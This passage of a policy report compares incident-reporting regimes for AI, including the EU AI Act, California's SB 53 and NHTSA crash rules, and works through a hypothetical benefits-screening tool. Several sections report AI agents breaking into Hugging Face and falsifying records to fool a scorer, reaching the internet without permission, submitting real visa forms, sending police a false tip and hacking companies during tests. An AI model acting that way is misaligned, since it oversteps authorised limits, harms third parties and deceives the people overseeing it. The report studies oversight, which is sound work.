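A ratio of 1.0 would not show that the tool is free of faults, though. If the other tools run on the same model, they may all misread back-payments, and comparing them with one another would not reveal the fault. The authority would have to group the reports by model as well as by tool, and the towns may not know which model they are using.

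The ratio also leaves out how many claims the tool screened. It would be 9.8 whether twenty wrongly stopped payments came from 40,000 claims (one in 2,000) or from four million (one in 200,000).

The ratio can change even when the number of stopped payments does not. If the vendor's login page broke and 200 officials complained, stopped payments would make up 20 out of 400 reports about the tool instead of 20 out of 200, and the ratio would fall from 9.8 to 4.9. A newspaper story about stopped payments could raise the ratio by prompting people to report old cases. A ratio of 9.8 does justify pulling the 20 files, where the back-payments would show up.

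### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order American carmakers to recall unsafe vehicles. Before 2021, it often heard about crashes involving automation late or not at all. In 2021 it issued a standing order covering two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems*, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some conditions. *Driver assistance* here means systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that steer and control speed while a human watches the road throughout.

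Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash had one of these results:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
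| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in a crash where the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Reporting does not depend on fault. A crash still counts if the system switched itself off five seconds before impact, or if the driver tried and failed to switch it on. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for confusion about who is driving. A crash also counts if the automated car touched nothing but somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's crash.

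The deadline starts when a company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A company that lacks some of the information must send what it has, explain why the rest is missing and correct the report later. A carmaker therefore cannot decline to report because the cause is uncertain, as an AI vendor might.

Only companies that NHTSA has named and served with the order must report. There are currently 106, including carmakers, software and parts suppliers, and operators of automated fleets. Car owners and dealers have no duty to report, and neither does a start-up that NHTSA has not yet added to the list. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

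#### The 2025 amendment and the order today

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, with effect from 16 June. The amendment dropped the one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes, the requirement to report some minor collisions, and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. When several companies are involved in the same crash, one report is now enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company remains responsible for making sure that somebody has filed the report.

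That last condition deals with two companies each waiting for the other to report. The amendment gives up some corroboration, which NASA values enough to ask for separate reports. A software supplier also can't easily tell whether its information differs from the carmaker's if the public version of the carmaker's report leaves out the description of the crash. But NHTSA estimates that the amendment will cut companies' combined work from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

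The order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office, which must approve federal paperwork, to renew its approval for three years. NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to add total mileage because the order is meant to give early warning, not to rate performance. A bill approved by a House committee in late May would also require incident reports from operators of automated commercial vehicles, according to Covington.

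#### From 21 reports to a recall

Between December 2025 and April 2026, the robotaxi company Avride reported 21 incidents under the order. Crash reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 6 May, according to its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). The cars, about 200 in all, had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid obstacles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the agency asked Avride for more information in June. On 19 August, Avride notified NHTSA of a recall because its software could make a vehicle move unexpectedly.

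NHTSA went from 21 collisions to a recall in a few months, without first settling who was to blame for each collision. It helped that all the reports came from one company and concerned one product. Reports of the towns' 20 stopped payments would have come from 20 organisations, perhaps under several product names.

A reporting rule triggered by crashes misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo recorded no collisions, so these incidents apparently fell outside the order and NHTSA had to learn of them in other ways. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened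 after that date.

#### Crashes that companies miss or report late

A company can report only the crashes it hears about. As NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains, most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and many of these cars send little data back to the manufacturer. The company may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts it, and may not realise that the order applies unless the owner mentions that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will tend to report more crashes than one whose cars don't, even if its cars are safer. NHTSA also does not adjust the counts for mileage or the number of cars, so they are not a fair way to rank companies.

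Companies with good data can still report late. In August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into crashes that Tesla had reported "several months or more" after they happened, although the deadline was generally one or five days. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The public also sees less than the regulator does. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the crash description, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. An outsider trying to connect several crashes to one fault would most need the first two. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from records with these gaps.

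### Evidence that reporting improves safety

NASA's system has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim credit it with finding hazards that no other source had revealed. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and collision-warning systems have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reporting. Counting reports does not resolve this, because a rise could mean more hazards or more willingness to report them.

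Individual cases are more persuasive. In 1998, American doctors began giving babies a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. By July 1999, the government's reporting system had received 15 reports of a rare bowel blockage in vaccinated babies. Health officials advised doctors to suspend use of the vaccine during an investigation. Early results supported a link between the vaccine and the blockage, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. If the officials had waited for proof, more babies would have had the vaccine in the meantime.

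The clearest statistical estimate in Wei and Heim's paper comes from Kesari's research on data-breach laws, which found that identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general. The requirement may have made companies more careful. A reporting requirement for AI could have a similar effect, but a company that loses customers' data usually knows whose data it lost, while the harm from an AI system can be much harder to trace.

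Under-reporting varies widely. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects and found that a median of 94% went unreported. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Employees of the air traffic service alone supplied 7% of those reports and added information to another 7%.

One likely reason for the difference is that a bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else, and a pilot, mechanic or airport worker can notice it. A side effect can look like the illness the drug was meant to treat. Similarly, a misread payslip looks like an ordinary clerical error. If caseworkers reported stopped payments as rarely as doctors report side effects, the authority would receive about one of the towns' 20 reports, and the proportional reporting ratio would be useless.

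### What could transfer to AI

Copying the aviation system has already failed once, on American railways. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Labour unions help to run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Close cooperation between AI companies and a regulator could also make the regulator too friendly to the industry.

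The incentive may not transfer either. A promise not to suspend a pilot's licence is valuable to the pilot, but a caseworker has no such licence and is more likely to fear a reprimand from the town, which a national regulator could not easily prevent. Some proposals would offer AI developers a safe harbour, but that would not protect the caseworker. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. That is encouraging, although people don't always do what they say they would in surveys.

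#### Many kinds of reporter

No single profession sees most AI failures. Pesticide reporting may be a closer model than aviation reporting, because farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state governments each hold part of the information. Wei and Heim suggest separate channels or forms for different groups. Even the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation worker. For the benefits tool, households could use one form to describe what happened and when, and the vendor could use another to submit logs.

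Separate channels work only if somebody can put the reports together. American cybersecurity is a cautionary example, because 22 federal agencies run at least 45 sets of reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. NHTSA's public crash data include a shared number for reports that seem to concern the same incident. An AI authority would need a similar number for each incident and another for each product, so that it could tell that the household's report about the "council website" and the vendor's report using a brand name concerned the same tool.

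#### Products that keep changing

A pill usually has the same active ingredient for years, but a vendor can update its software every week, and the model company can change the model it runs on. If the benefits tool had ten versions in a year and the authority counted each one separately, each version would average two stopped payments, again below the minimum of three. If the authority combined all the versions, reports about an old fault would keep the ratio high after the vendor had fixed it.

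The practical way to identify which version was running is to record the date and time of every incident. A household can supply at least the date, and the vendor can then look up the version if it has kept a record of its own updates and the model company's. NHTSA could question Waymo's correction because it could sort the school-bus incidents into those before and after 17 November.

#### Counting use

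Exposure, meaning how often people use a product, is easier to measure for many AI tools than for pills, because a company can count the requests its servers receive. The difficulty is getting companies to share the number. NHTSA leaves mileage out of the first report and can ask for it if it opens an investigation. The same order makes sense for AI. A town could report a stopped payment immediately, and the authority could ask the vendor how many claims it had screened once a ratio looked suspicious.

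Better counting would also reduce the disadvantage to vendors that log failures carefully. A vendor that logs every failure will appear to have more failures than one that logs none, just as a carmaker with better crash data appears to have more crashes. Usage figures would not fully solve this, because they correct for how much people use a product but not for how many of its failures go unnoticed. An authority would do better to treat the reports as leads to investigate than to publish a ranking of vendors.

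#### A trigger that does not depend on cause

The 30-second rule is probably the part of the crash order most useful for AI. It makes reporting depend on whether the system was on, which people can often check in a log, rather than on whether the system caused the crash, which is harder to determine. A similar rule for benefits could require a report whenever a town restored a payment that had stopped within a month of a software flag. This would also catch some ordinary clerical errors, but the analysts could sort those out later, and caseworkers would not have to say that the software was at fault.

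Such a rule suits harm that happens at a clear moment, such as a payment stopping on a particular day. When a person's health declines over months of conversations with a chatbot, there is no equivalent of an impact to count back from. Reporting on suspicion is a better model for that kind of harm, although it produces false alarms and misses cases. Both approaches require somebody to know that AI was involved.

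## Who must report under current AI laws

Lawmakers have only begun to write reporting duties for AI. The EU has one duty for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. California's has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. A company can have to report under any of them without being at fault. They differ mainly in how much harm it takes to trigger a report:

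| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, largest models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A death, other serious harm, or a breach of rights law | The same | Four "critical safety incidents", three of which require harm | The same four |
| Causal link | "Directly or indirectly"; a reasonable likelihood is enough | "Directly or indirectly" | Depends on the category | As in California |
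| Who reports | The system's provider; deployers pass on what they find | The model's provider | The developer of a frontier model | The developer of a frontier model |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Are reports combined? | National authorities notify the Commission, but nobody has the job of combining reports | The AI Office receives them all, with no duty to combine them | In a yearly summary | In a yearly report |
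| What the public sees | No individual reports | No individual reports | The summary, without names | The yearly report |

### The EU rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national product-safety regulator, of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

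- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for infrastructure failures and "widespread infringements", which are broadly violations that harm people's collective interests in several EU countries.

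Under the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, an AI failure is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. This holds even if a human made a decision in between. In one of the draft's examples, a lender refuses somebody a loan because a system wrongly marked them as unreliable. The vendor's warning flag works in much the same way, so the vendor could not avoid reporting just because it was the town that stopped the payment.

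The Commission's test is slightly narrower than the one Porter and colleagues suggest. If a clerk would have stopped the same payment by mistake, the household would have lost its money even without the tool. The tool would then fail the Commission's test, but Porter and colleagues would still count it as a cause.

The draft also excludes harm from unexpected use or unexpected user mistakes. A vendor could argue that it meant its flags for human review and that the towns misused them by stopping payments automatically. This argument is weak because the duty still covers foreseeable misuse, and a busy benefits office can easily be expected to automate a flag. Still, the exclusion gives the vendor a reason to dispute who misused the tool before reporting anything.

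#### Is a stopped payment serious?

The benefits tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them. A provider can claim an exemption for a tool that does only narrow preparatory work, but not if the tool profiles people, and estimating a claimant's income from a payslip probably counts as profiling.

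Showing that the harm is serious is harder. The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious", but does not use that word for breaches of rights law. Under a literal reading, a single wrongly stopped payment might be reportable if it broke, say, the data protection rules on accuracy or automated decisions. The Commission's draft rejects that reading and counts only significant, large-scale breaches, because otherwise authorities would receive too many reports that need no action.

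The concern is reasonable, but the draft gives no number for "large scale", and its examples mostly involve discrimination, such as a credit system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods. A vendor that knew about all 20 stopped payments could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. Guidance cannot change the Act, so a court could still adopt the literal reading. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025 but does not appear to have published a final version.

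Property damage is another possible ground for reporting. The draft lists the effect on someone's livelihood as a factor to consider, which would help a household that had lost its rent money. But it also measures damage against an object's purchase price, so it was probably written with broken machines in mind rather than missing payments.

#### What the town must do

The town has its own duties under Article 26. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, it takes over the vendor's reporting duty. This addresses the risk that each waits for the other, because the town must send its notice whatever it expects the vendor to do.

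Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. A town might therefore have to tell the vendor about a single stopped payment, even if it was not serious enough to report to the authority. The vendor could then notice that 20 towns had reported the same error. This is the Act's best route for finding the fault, but it works only if a caseworker suspects the tool and the vendor is willing to investigate.

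The deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves it unclear whose knowledge counts. The deployer's knowledge probably matters only when the deployer has to report. On another reading, if a town waited three weeks to tell the vendor about an incident, the vendor could miss the deadline before learning of it.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft, such alterations include software updates. The vendor could still change its flagging rule in an afternoon if it notified the authorities first, a small burden that would help preserve the evidence.

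#### The date

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, follow on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both sets of rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

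A duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little effect until the rules on those systems apply, so the vendor appears to have nothing it must report before December 2027. The wait could be longer for a tool the towns had already bought. As originally passed, the Act gave providers and deployers of older systems for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changed significantly.

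### The EU rule for the largest models

Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have a separate reporting duty. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55, as quoted by act legal, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

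Schwab and colleagues argue that a duty without a stated period can never be breached. That slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could surely call six months of silence "undue", but a company has more room to argue about two weeks. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, from two days for infrastructure failures to 15 days for many other harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, the Commission published a matching report template in November 2025.

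If the payslip model were large enough, its maker could also have a duty to report the stopped payments, because the misreading indirectly caused them. But the harm would also have to be serious, and the company could not report on the benefits tool if it did not know the tool existed. The vendor would report to a national authority and the model company to the AI Office, so reports on the same incident could go to different places. The 2026 amendments avoid this for some providers, broadly those that make both the model and the system, by directing their Article 73 reports to the AI Office too.

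### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
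- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test meant to elicit such deception.

Only the fourth requires no harm. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

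New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act adopts California's definition but sets a shorter deadline. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that both RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report and use essentially the same definition of an incident.

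The benefits case falls outside all three state laws. Neither the vendor nor the towns train frontier models. The model company might, but misreading a payslip is neither a theft of weights nor a loss of control, so even a resulting death would not qualify. Small changes to the facts matter much more in the EU:

| What the tool does | EU, Article 73, once the high-risk rules apply | California, New York and Illinois |
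|---|---|---|
| A caseworker spots a wrong flag before the payment stops | No report | No report |
| It stops one household's payment | Probably no report under the draft guidance | No report |
| It stops 20 payments, one in each town | Doubtful | No report |
| It stops thousands of payments in three countries | The vendor reports within 15 days, or two if this is a widespread infringement | No report |
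| A stopped payment probably leads to a death | The vendor reports within 10 days | No report |

Other American rules would not require a report either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it matters to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. Neither rule applies to the benefits tool, because nobody broke into it or took anyone's data.

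### The Hugging Face breach under both laws

OpenAI notified the EU about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Officials in California said the attack did not reach the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Three of the four categories clearly do not apply. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third, and the damage was far from catastrophic, which rules out the second. The fourth is a closer fit. The agents tried to fool the scorer, and some falsified records. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the deception would also have to be aimed at the company's controls or monitoring, and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the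 definition.

California still sued OpenAI over the attack, so a company can face penalties for an incident that, by the state's own account, it did not have to report. Separating the duty to report from blame is supposed to bring in reports from companies that did nothing wrong. Here it left a company accused of wrongdoing with no duty to report, and the public learned of the breach because Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

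The EU's definition is easier to meet because a breach of rights law is enough, even without an injury or a billion dollars of damage. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and if any contained personal data, the attack may have broken data protection law. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, although Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance is not binding.

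After being notified, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### How a similar incident could escape EU reporting

Bastians and Herbosch think that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The two main grounds for doubt concern the harm and the model.

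Breaking into a computer is not one of the four kinds of harm in the Act. If an agent entered a company's network, read no personal data, damaged nothing and left, it would be hard to say which harm had occurred. Fischer and Presta think that even the Hugging Face attack arguably fell outside the list, and they add that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed no personal data. On this view, whether an escape must be reported depends largely on what the agent happens to find.

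A second OpenAI incident, involving the software package service RubyGems, has already tested this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. If this incident was not serious enough, OpenAI had no duty to report it.

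The other doubt is whether the Act covers unreleased models. In 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. A "provider" is whoever places a model on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack never left OpenAI's research systems, so the company could argue that it had no reporting duty for that model.

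Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, disagrees and warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. The Act's preamble partly supports this view. It exempts a company's own model from these duties when it is used for purely internal processes, but only if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that breaks into another company's customer data might well fail that last condition. However, a preamble helps to interpret a law and cannot override its definitions.

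The Act seems to have been written for finished products, but agents can do damage well before a product is finished. The Commission's investigation suggests that it believes it has the right to ask about unreleased models, but no court has yet ruled on whether it does. The argument that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models would not apply to a released model involved in the same incident.

The AI Office can also learn about an unreported incident by requesting information from suppliers. Zhang describes requests that the Office sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, which the Commission confirmed on 29 August 2026. The first request concerned systemic risk. Such requests partly make up for a narrow reporting duty, but a regulator has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask.

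### The visa forms and the US federal process

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted real applications for American visas. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

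Anthropic itself told the government about this incident, though no law clearly required it to. Nobody was hurt, so California's harm-based categories do not apply, and 20 incomplete forms do not obviously amount to any of the harms on the EU's list.

The White House responded within days. Its AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force because the administration calls AI "super intelligence", said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials. The next day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing.

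Their guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers can report both to the three agencies. They should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and find the root cause before resuming operation.

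This trigger is much broader than California's or the EU's because it doesn't depend on harm. Hoefer thinks the visa forms look a lot like a control incident. That seems right, though somebody could dispute whether 20 incomplete forms are "significant". The trigger still wouldn't cover the benefits tool, since its model did the job it was given, but did it badly.

The definition does require one judgment about attribution, because an incident does not count if its primary cause was an outsider directing the agent, for example through hidden instructions on a web page. A company may not know on the first day whether that happened. The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, though one event can be both. In July, Hugging Face knew only that somebody had attacked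 it, and OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anybody. A reporting process that assigned each event to a single category at the start could have kept the two companies' accounts separate.

#### When the clock starts

In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months.

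Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The deadlines in the EU and California run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report on time. Short deadlines therefore do little to speed up reports of incidents that companies are slow to detect, though a law cannot sensibly require companies to report what they don't know.

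According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A rule that accepts incomplete first reports, as Article 73 does, would remove OpenAI's reason for waiting.

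#### What Washington has settled since

Much of the federal process remains undecided. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The duty to disclose "immediately" comes from a statement by the task force, and the detailed practices are voluntary.

In September, before the visa forms came to light, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. An auditor might find incidents that a company had missed or kept quiet about, but audits don't replace a rule about whom to tell and when.

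### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

In a working paper, Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI, as of the end of July 2026, in twenty places that host no leading developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Eight of the twenty impose no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany impose none of their own, but EU law applies there directly.

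The study included only rules written with general-purpose AI in mind, so a country listed as having "no duty" may still require some reports under other laws. A Canadian hospital, for example, may have to report a faulty medical device that uses AI. The study counted recommendations and strategies as well as binding law, so the eight countries listed as having no duty have not even recommended reporting general-purpose AI failures.

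The study divides a reporting duty into four parts: someone to report to, a triggering event, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Of 27 provisions on reporting, 19 specify no consequence. Only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule requiring courts to report harm from generative AI within 72 hours. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study has a binding rule in force that requires model providers to report serious incidents.

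Some countries use reporting channels built for other purposes. South Korea has a general AI law but put incident reporting in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. India relies partly on its cyberattack rules, some of which set a six-hour deadline. Using existing channels is quick because the regulator already knows the companies, but reports are still required only for the events those channels were built to cover. Schwab and colleagues warn that an AI incident may create no duty to report if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction, and the benefits case involves none of these.

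#### Nobody holds the combined picture

In all twenty jurisdictions, each organisation reports only on what it controls, so a provider reports on its own model and a deployer reports on its own use of it. Schwab and colleagues found no rule requiring anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare reports on different models, and no body responsible for maintaining an overview of the reports. By contrast, some financial rules require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause.

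At least in the EU, the gap is more that no one is assigned to combine incident reports than that the reports aren't shared. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission's draft guidance lists spotting harmful patterns among the aims of reporting. The Commission could therefore combine the reports, but they would cover only incidents that were serious on their own.

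The 20 towns' vendor could do some of this work because it supplies them all. It would be harder if each town had bought its tool from a different vendor and all the tools ran on the same model. Each vendor would hear of one stopped payment, and the model company might hear of none. An authority would need the model's name in every report to see the connection.

If an unknown person forged the employment records, the vendor could still have a duty to report without identifying that person, because the duty would require only a reasonable likelihood that its tool had contributed. But if nobody can tell which product was involved, no provider has the duty, and the laws do not assign it to anyone else.

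### What the public may see

A report under Article 73 goes to the national authority, which must take appropriate measures within seven days. The authority also informs the Commission and, if the incident involves a breach of rights law, the public bodies that protect those rights. The article does not require anyone to publish the report, and Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential information such as trade secrets. The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but it does not record their failures. According to GovAI, the EU does not require independent investigations of incidents or make developers share lessons with the rest of the industry.

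California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an aggregated, anonymised summary each year. Readers will see roughly how many incidents there were, but probably not whether two involved the same company or model. New York will have a new office within its financial regulator, and the governor's staff said when she signed the law that this office would issue annual reports.

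Members of the public can submit information more easily than they can obtain it. California's reporting channel accepts reports from the public as well as developers, but a household's stopped payment would not be a qualifying incident. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, towns will also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A household could then learn that software was involved and complain without knowing who was at fault for the error. If all 20 households complained, the authority would have a record of every case, but the Act would not require it to compare them.

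## Proposals for reporting without first assigning blame

Researchers have proposed ways to close these gaps in the law, and most would work before anyone knows who was at fault. Almost none has been properly tested with AI, so the evidence comes mostly from other industries and from what went wrong in recent incidents.

The research organisation GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, aimed at the developers of the most capable models. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the need for each of them:

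| GovAI recommends | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | Agents reached the internet without permission in May, and OpenAI had no clear duty to tell anyone |
| Covering training, evaluation and internal use | The main model was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that EU law did not cover it |
| Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the dates they could examine |
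| More reliable attribution of agents | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| Rules on which data developers must keep | Investigators depended on the transcripts OpenAI could supply |
| Trials of safe harbours for early, candid reports | California sued OpenAI after the company had disclosed the attack |
| Plans to fix failures, checks that developers carry them out, and lessons for the whole industry | EU law did not require OpenAI to share its lessons with competitors |

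The vendor and the towns in the benefits case don't develop frontier models, so these recommendations would not apply to them. But a law could extend most of the same mechanisms to smaller companies and public bodies.

### Triggers that people can check

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that under the broadest category in the American state laws, a company must decide whether a model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen before it knows whether that category applies. Answering those questions usually takes an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would let deception or loss of control trigger a report but require neither. An event could also trigger a report if it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety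 or security.

A company could still argue about what it had expected. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that a problem concerned safety, or answered the regulator in confusing language. One later recalled its cars for the problems it had disputed. A reporting trigger is harder to dodge if, like the 30-second rule for car crashes, it names an event that leaves a trace, such as an agent connecting to a network outside its test environment.

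Near misses also need a reporting trigger. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so reporting them all would take a great deal of paperwork. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a short notice when a trigger covers many kinds of event and a detailed account when it covers only a few. Companies could also report routine matters at regular intervals instead of one at a time. A town could send a monthly count of the flags its caseworkers had overruled, and write a full report only when a payment had stopped.

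Such a count would reward towns that kept no record of overruled flags, since they would have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments. If a company's duty to report depends only on what its assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company does best by assessing as little as possible. Towns therefore have to be required to keep the record before they are required to report from it.

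#### Open models and deployed agents

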